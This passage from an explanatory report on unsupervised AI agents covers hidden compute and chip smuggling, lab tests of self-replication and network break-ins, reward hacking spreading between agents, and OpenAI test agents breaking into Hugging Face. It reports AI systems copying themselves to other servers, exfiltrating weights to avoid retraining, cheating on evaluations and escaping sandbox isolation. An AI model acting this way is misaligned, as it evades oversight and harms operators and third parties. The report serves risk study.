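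Finally, nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall it, so somebody would have to find each operator and persuade them to stop. Even if that worked 99% of the time, about ten out of 1,000 operators would keep running the model, and the chance that all 1,000 would stop is less than 1 in 20,000.

### The case for many operators

Having few operators reduces *n*, but it also lets a single mistake or bad leader affect everyone. If one company or government ran nearly all the capable agents, nobody else would have the means to resist it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that open weights may be the only way for an AI system to truly belong to its user, and could decide whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He adds that hobbyists would not be ruining something the big companies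 have under control, because nobody yet knows how to align AI.

More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights in the summer of 2026. Some had commercial reasons. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia benefits if many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. But the essay also takes seriously the argument that a variety of models may make power less concentrated and prevent a single way of thinking from taking over. Variety would also make simultaneous failures less likely.

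Many well-meaning operators could also keep dangerous ones in check. If 990 of 1,000 operators are well-meaning and all have similar resources, the well-meaning ones together have 99 times as much AI labour as the rest and can use it to find flaws, block fraud and trace attackers. Small organisations may need open-weight models to take part in this defence. They can run such models privately, without sending sensitive data to a supplier or worrying that the supplier will withdraw the model. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng described the 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

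Alexander argues for waiting before banning open weights. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if they are aligned, they can warn people and help them prepare. He expects the balance between attack and defence to favour humanity afterwards too. He thinks AI will make criminals' attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react, or overreact, to the first serious harm. He admits this argument has an important weakness, because bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempt while an attack would still be small. He also doesn't extend the argument to a superintelligent system trying to take over, because it would try to hide until it was ready.

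A late ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. How much those copies matter depends on how quickly better defences make them obsolete.

Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Lambert had argued that if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with risks accelerating but not jumping to a new level. After many serious software vulnerabilities became public in October, he revisited this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He was nervous but largely stood by it, conceding that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. So far, this supports the view that wide access to strong hacking tools need not cause immediate collapse, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for later models.

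In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had also called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a blessing. He counted from when a capability exists inside a company, while AISI's estimate of four to seven months starts at a model's release, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, AISI's shrinking estimate suggests defenders can't count on a year's delay.

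### Would weak agents be outcompeted?

An economic objection applies to self-funding agents, which earn the money to pay for their own compute. Such an agent would have to compete for customers and chips with companies that have better models and far more money. A model that could have made a fortune ten years ago would earn little today, because everyone has a better one. On this view, an agent's success depends on its ability relative to its competitors, and an unsupervised agent on a small budget would always be behind. If it grew, it would also become easier to notice.

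The usual reply is that an agent doesn't have to win to survive. Governments have spent heavily on fighting insurgencies and criminal hacking networks but have rarely eliminated them. These groups survive partly because they are split into many small cells, so losing one does not expose the rest. Agents spread across many places might be similarly persistent, and each group would need only enough hardware to run a model. This analogy makes survival plausible, but human groups also rely on sympathisers, safe territory and loyalty, which agents might lack.

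The two positions are more compatible than they appear. People who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate can accept that such agents would never control even 5% of the world's chips, and that governments could shut them out of most of the supply. Staying small would limit what the agents could do, perhaps to fraud and vandalism, but their size would be less reassuring if a small group could cause a catastrophe.

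The economic objection also does little to rule out misuse. A criminal or a government that pays for an agent's hardware doesn't need the agent to make a profit, and a wealthy operator can keep a weak agent running indefinitely.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Let *c* be the share of failures that defenders contain before they do serious harm. The average number of harmful failures a year is then

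*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

If the number of operators rises from 10 to 1,000 and *p* stays the same, defenders who contained 90% of failures must contain 99.9% to keep the harm from rising. Supporters of wide access expect AI to improve defence that much, or expect well-meaning operators to reduce *p*. Opponents expect attackers to gain at least as much from the same models.

The evidence from computer security is mixed. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview show that AI can help defenders repair software on a large scale. But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. An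 attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website, and faster updates would give attackers less time.

*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that attackers will get strong models anyway, so governments and companies should concentrate on helping defenders adopt AI first. Uren (2026) similarly interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that they no longer believe anyone can restrict these models' abilities to harmless users.

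Average progress in defence may hide large differences between targets. As *the dual use gap* notes, an attacker can try the same method on many weak targets, while defence has to work in each organisation's own messy systems. With AI on both sides, a large bank may be safer while a town council with one part-time technician may be less safe.

The outlook for defence is worse in biology than in software. Engineers can repair a flawed program and send the new version to millions of computers within days. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* strongly favours open software in general, but it describes human bodies as a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target and raises the concern that attack will therefore far outpace defence in the long term. Vaccines, air filtration and protective equipment can make people harder to infect, but somebody has to manufacture and distribute them, and AI can speed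 up that work far less than it can speed up software repair.

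## Estimates of how much computing power escapes oversight

Hardware largely determines how many people could run a strong agent unsupervised and how many copies each could run. The model weights must fit in the chips' memory, so their size sets the smallest installation that can run the agent well.

### What one copy needs

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each number takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the size of the file is

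10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

The H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 GB of memory, so a 500 GB model needs seven of them. In practice, an operator would use one standard server with eight. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a real open-weight model of this size. A model ten times larger would need 63 chips.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 GB, which fits on 18 H100s, or on three eight-chip servers with 520 GB to spare. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips also has enough memory, at 288 GB per chip. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an earlier model of the same size, lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least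 64 chips, but that is probably advice for companies that want to serve many customers quickly. An operator who accepts slower answers could manage with fewer.

Sharing one set of weights among many conversations saves time as well as memory. To produce each token, the chips have to read weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic if there is only one conversation. Operators therefore process many conversations together, so that the conversations share each reading. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. The rest have to stay in memory because the next token may need them, but they add nothing to the arithmetic.

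Kimi K3's published design implies that keeping track of a 100,000-token conversation takes about 2.7 GB of extra memory. If K3.1 Pro is similar, the spare 520 GB on three H100 servers would hold at most about 190 such conversations, and fewer in practice because other software also needs memory.

The conversations also share the chips' processing time, which limits each agent's speed. Suppose each of the 190 agents produces 30 tokens a second, or 108,000 an hour. If they need as many tokens as GPT-5 did for an hour of human work, each would work at about human speed at best, and perhaps at a tenth of that. Running day and night, the 24 chips would then do the weekly work of between 90 and 900 full-time employees, counting only tasks that the model can do. These rough figures suggest that three servers could supply as much labour as a medium-sized criminal organisation.

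### Who owns the world's AI chips, and what they can see

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of them, up from 63% in early 2024. The total must be much larger now, since Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

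Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Even perfect supervision inside those developers would therefore probably leave most of the world's AI chips uncovered.

A large cloud company knows which account is using its chips, how many, and for how long, and it can cut the account off. It usually doesn't look at what the customer is computing, and sometimes it can't. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can conceal a program, its inputs and its outputs. Customers can have legitimate privacy reasons for using them, but the chip's owner may then know only that somebody is paying for the chip. Meta, by contrast, has no cloud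 business and uses its chips for its own products and research, which outsiders can't inspect.

The remaining 29%, or roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to a mixed group for which Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI are probably the most important part of this group. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centre capacity, and there are at least dozens more. Government-backed projects outside the United States accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies own most of that hardware. Chinese companies, research laboratories and businesses that run models privately hold much of the rest.

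Small cloud providers can monitor their customers about as well as large ones can, but a government may know little about the provider itself. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Chinese companies. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. The rentals were generally legal because American export rules restrict where chips go and who owns them more than who uses them remotely.

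A private owner sees everything that happens on its own machines and usually has no duty to report it. These machines are the clearest case of unmonitored compute and the hardest to count. The totals here exclude gaming graphics cards, which can run smaller models.

The margins of error are also far larger than the amount of computing power an operator needs. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. No survey of this kind could detect an operator with 24 chips, which are about one part in 800,000 of the total.

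### Chips smuggled past export controls

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how many chips a government can lose track of while looking for them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

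Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the number of smuggled chips. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. The two results roughly agree, but the methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on investigative reporting and may count some of the same chips. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

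Other evidence supports this conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used public records to count diverted chips and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

Individual cases are often less clear. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Whether or not any chips were smuggled, Nvidia lost track of about 50,000 chips belonging to a major customer, at least for a time.

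However, smuggled chips may still be monitored. The buyer knows what the chips are being used for, and the building's owner and the Chinese authorities may know too. Many buyers seem to be ordinary companies that want to train or run models. The 660,000 figure therefore measures how much hardware is outside American control, and only an unknown fraction of that hardware is outside anyone's control.

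Small chip purchases are more worrying than large ones when the concern is unsupervised agents. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many other sellers sold dozens a month. A $120 million order prompted an inspection by Nvidia staff because of its size. An operator who needs only 24 chips can stay well below the size that draws such an inspection.

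### Renting strangers' chips

Some networks let people rent out their own chips to strangers over the internet, usually for cryptocurrency. An operator could use one without owning hardware or dealing with a conventional cloud company. Each machine's owner may be able to inspect it, but might see only a piece of a larger job. Neither the owner nor whoever runs the network necessarily knows who the customer is.

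These networks are much smaller than they look. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The larger number includes old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024. Many networks also depend on subsidies. Chutes, part of the Bittensor network, pays its hardware providers 20 to 40 times more in tokens than it earns from customers, so its capacity could shrink if the tokens lost their value.

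No independent body measures how much usable capacity these networks have. Allen and colleagues add that supporters of decentralised AI have mostly shown that it is feasible, and have not rigorously compared its cost with that of ordinary data centres. A few thousand active devices would still be plenty for one operator if enough of them had large memories and fast connections to one another. But splitting a very large model across home internet connections would make it very slow.

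### Training a model across many sites

Running a downloaded model gives an operator only what somebody else has already built. If scattered machines could also train a leading model, governments could no longer rely on watching large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company spreading one training run over several of its own data centres and a community pooling computers over the internet with nobody in charge.

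Large corporate training runs remain easy to see even when they are spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each using about 800 megawatts, more than twice the power of xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis.

Slow connections are an obstacle to community training. In ordinary training, every machine processes some data, works out how the weights should change, and shares the result with the others before continuing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one such exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

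A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality. Developers can cut communication further by rounding the numbers they send or sending only the most important ones. But the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a single data centre for the same result.

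At the end of 2025, the largest completed models trained this way had 8 to 40 billion parameters and had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Wu calls it the largest effort of its kind to date and reports that it matched commercially used open-weight models on standard tests. The network behind it had about a three-hundredth of the training capacity of a leading data centre when Epoch AI examined it in December 2025.

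The computing power used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The equipment on Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy the AI hardware for a frontier run by 2025 standards, but Bitcoin's participants earn money, unlike Folding@home's volunteers.

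### Why running a model is easier to hide

A leading data centre holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents and uses hundreds of megawatts. It needs a grid connection, cooling and a very large building, all of which leave public traces. The 24 H100s that hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in a small server room and use about 34 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as five home electric car chargers.

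The difference is less clear in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights based on how well it did. Most of the work is running the model, which scattered machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised AI, used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. An unsupervised group would therefore struggle greatly to build a leading model from scratch, but it might download one and make it better at a particular task.

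### What an unsupervised operator could assemble

In several smuggling cases for which Epoch AI lists a value, the chips cost about $25,000 per H100-equivalent before any black-market markup. At that price, and with 24 H100s for each set of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, various amounts of hardware would support the following:

| H100s | Where this number comes from | Cost of chips | Sets of weights | Agents at once, at most |
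|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Three ordinary servers | $600,000 | 1 | 190 |
| 300 | A common black-market order in China | $7.5 million | 12 | 2,300 |
| 2,000 | A single large order that one seller described | $50 million | 83 | 16,000 |
| 50,000 | Chips that Nvidia at first could not find at Megaspeed | $1.25 billion | 2,083 | 400,000 |

The estimated number of agents could easily be several times too high or too low. Longer conversations need more memory, but newer chips have more of it, and about half of the computing hardware smuggled in 2025 was probably newer than the H100. Black-market buyers may also pay up to twice the manufacturer's price. An operator could rent chips instead of buying them, or an agent might rent them for itself.

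A wealthy individual or a criminal group could plausibly afford the computing power in the first row and perhaps the second. A medium-sized company could afford the third, but the last probably requires a government or a very large business. The 10,000 copies imagined earlier would need about 1,270 chips, costing about $32 million, though they would probably work at human speed or slower instead of at ten times human speed.

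Know-your-customer rules for chip sellers and cloud companies could make larger installations harder to hide, but they would do less to expose 24 chips that somebody already owns. An operator on that scale may find it harder to get an agent to do anything useful for weeks without help than to hide the chips.

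## Laboratory tests of replication, break-ins and the spread of misconduct

Hidden hardware is of limited use to an agent unless it can work for long periods without help. Researchers have tested parts of this ability on isolated networks, mainly whether agents can copy a model to new machines, break into company systems, and pick up misconduct from one another. Most of these tests measure capability. The researchers tell an agent to do something harmful and record whether it succeeds. Measuring propensity, which is whether the agent would try without being told, requires different experiments.

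### Copying a model to another machine

To replicate, an agent has to get into another computer with suitable chips, move its weights (a very large file) there, install the software that runs the model, and start the new copy. Two projects from 2025 tested only parts of this sequence. Pan and colleagues got an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, to copy itself in 70% of attempts, but had given it direct access to the destination computer, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, covered 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out weights, setting up on new hardware and continuing to run. With ten tries at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the groups.

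The RepliBench result is weaker than it sounds. A model that succeeds on 7% of tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so a model could do well without being able to complete all the steps in a row.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in more than 1,000 runs. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. The second machine ran a website with one fairly simple security flaw and no other defences. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy responded to requests.

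| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
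| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the Claude and GPT models are closed. Claude Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Claude Opus 4. The samples are small, however. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 50%, so its apparent tie with Qwen3.6-27B is only approximate.

Refusals make a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of 82 runs. But the researchers found that refusals by the Qwen models were inconsistent and depended on the wording of the request. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train its refusals away. The rates without refusals are therefore the better guide for an operator running an open-weight model on private hardware.

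The Claude models had more trouble producing a working copy on the second machine than breaking into it. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the machine in all 36 runs, but it moved the model's files there in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Almost all the improvement came in moving files and installing software. When the open-weight models failed at this stage, the usual causes were slow transfers and a lack of space in the model's working memory, which better supporting software might fix.

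### A chain across four countries

The researchers then rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server with a single instruction and left it alone. The agent broke into the American server and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or just under an hour for each copy. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

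One such chain shows that the process is possible but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed. In separate tests of the second and third links of a chain, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% and 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. For the number of copies to grow, each copy must on average produce more than one other before somebody shuts it down. At those rates, reaching that threshold would take about 11 to 17 attempts. If each attempt lasted 30 to 60 minutes, the time the researchers give for one replication, a copy would need between 6 and 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, so time might not be the main obstacle.

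Finding enough targets would probably be harder. Each of the 11 to 17 attempts would need a new server as easy to enter as the ones in the experiment, and real servers usually have several layers of defence. The test websites also stored login details for the machines they ran on, which real websites rarely do. The researchers named each target for the agent, but an agent on the open internet would have to find its own. Any server it found would also need chips with enough memory to run the model, and few servers have them. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but did not test it.

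The closed models in the experiment copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than themselves because they had no access to their own weights. To copy itself, a closed model acting alone would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems. Its size might also be a problem. The Qwen model takes up about 119 GB, which takes roughly 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1,400 GB, would take more than three hours and would then need at least 18 H100 chips to run. Weaker models can therefore spread more easily than strong ones. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, needs only one data centre chip and is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

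Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model, and that Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that automatically require stronger safeguards.

### Copying without an instruction

A criminal can tell an agent to copy itself. If the operator has given no such order, the danger depends on the agent's propensity to copy itself anyway.

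One way to test for self-replication is to give a model a reason to copy itself. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues introduced a test in which a model has limited resources and faces a persistent threat of termination. They check whether it seizes additional resources or tries to ensure its own survival. The report assesses 13 models overall, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Kimi K2. A scenario like this can reveal behaviour that ordinary use would seldom trigger. It is less useful for estimating how often that behaviour would occur, since few agents work under a constant threat of deletion, and a model might also copy itself because the scenario makes this look like the expected solution.

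Earlier experiments suggest that whether models try to copy themselves depends heavily on the circumstances. According to Air and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and the task put them under pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025, although success rates on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

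These results concern older models. More recent evidence on unprompted misconduct is less reassuring, though it concerns break-ins rather than replication. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on.

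### Breaking into company networks

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder also reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

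Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route through its network for models to find. It is AISI's hardest range and represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

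GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, about as much as two or three hours of an engineer's time. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The agents received a goal but no directions for reaching it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

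Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic security software but had no security team to respond to alarms. It was also small and lacked the cloud services most companies depend on, which gave an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. A configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the agents effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold, although they had no login details. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the agents can move through a network than of how well they can get into one from outside.

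The lack of a security team is the most important of these limits, because a victim's security team can still watch its own network when nobody monitors the agent's cluster. Zero Energy can't show whether an agent would get past alert defenders or keep its access once they noticed it.

The lack of internet access may also have held the agents back, and AISI regards the results as a minimum. In other tests, AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when it allows them more computing power. An operator with a large hidden cluster might therefore get better performance from a model than its test scores suggest.

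The tests were run without safeguards, so they are less representative of public use but more relevant to unsupervised agents. GPT-6.2 Astra is closed, so an unsupervised operator would need to steal its weights or wait for an open-weight equivalent. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security, an equivalent could appear between about March and June 2027.

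*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a separate evaluator, Irregular, reports clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A good score gained by exploiting a flaw in the test may overstate an agent's skill, and the cheating is itself concerning.

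### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents working together on a large cluster would probably read and build on one another's work, so one agent's misconduct could influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with several automatic tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

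When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that read a record showing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

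Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) went on to cheat. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that passes the test. If the second explanation is important, operators may need to delete rejected cheats from the shared record as well as mark them, but nobody has yet tested this.

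Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and each network contained one agent that Vaid set up to cheat in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In the networks, most agents had a cheating neighbour because of how events unfolded, and some might have cheated anyway.

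Warnings substantially reduced cheating, which reached only 12% when honest agents told others about the faulty test. Timing also mattered in another experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

The habit was also fairly easy to interrupt. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

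The network experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the task. The offence was also minor, and it is unclear whether agents would copy something more serious, such as stealing a password.

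Vaid's results matter to the risk from many operators mostly within each operator's cluster. Ten thousand copies that share a record are unlikely to fail independently, and on unmonitored hardware there may be nobody to correct that record. Agents on unrelated clusters normally share no such record, although they might influence one another through public code or online forums.

### Which earlier conclusions still hold

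Both broad evidence reviews of 2026 relied on models that are now old. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods, and in October Uuk and colleagues called the evidence on replication "speculative".

The judgement on replication needs revision. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of its runs. It is the only closed model in Palisade's table as old as the ones that Uuk and colleagues considered, so reviewers who looked only at such models would have had little reason for alarm. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate and the chain across four countries show that agents can copy a model to an easy target when told to. How far they would get against ordinary servers on the internet is still speculative.

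Later tests have also superseded some findings about long tasks. In February, Liu and colleagues reported that agents consistently failed hacking challenges that required long planning and seldom recovered from errors. By November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models could repair their own tools and keep working towards a goal for many hours.

Uuk and colleagues objected that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. Their objection also applies to the newer studies, which all used simplified tasks or undefended targets. It is now weaker for break-ins, because agents being tested in the summer of 2026 broke into real companies' systems.

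The *International AI Safety Report*'s conclusion about sustained operation has held up better. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took longer than 42.6 hours, but AISI supplied the computing power and nobody tried to interrupt the agent. An agent operating independently for months would have to pay for its hardware, replace lost machines, and avoid attracting attention while continuing to earn money. The tests described here covered some of these abilities separately, but none required an agent to combine them for even a week.

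## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. This is the best-documented case of agents gaining internet access they were not supposed to have, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let three outsiders study the agents' records. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

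The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so in Sourbut's terms the agents broke out and broke in but did not fully escape. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point if the people in charge had known what was happening.

### The test and the gap in its isolation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to find out the most a model can do.

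Many of the tasks are probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the flaws can't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual protections.

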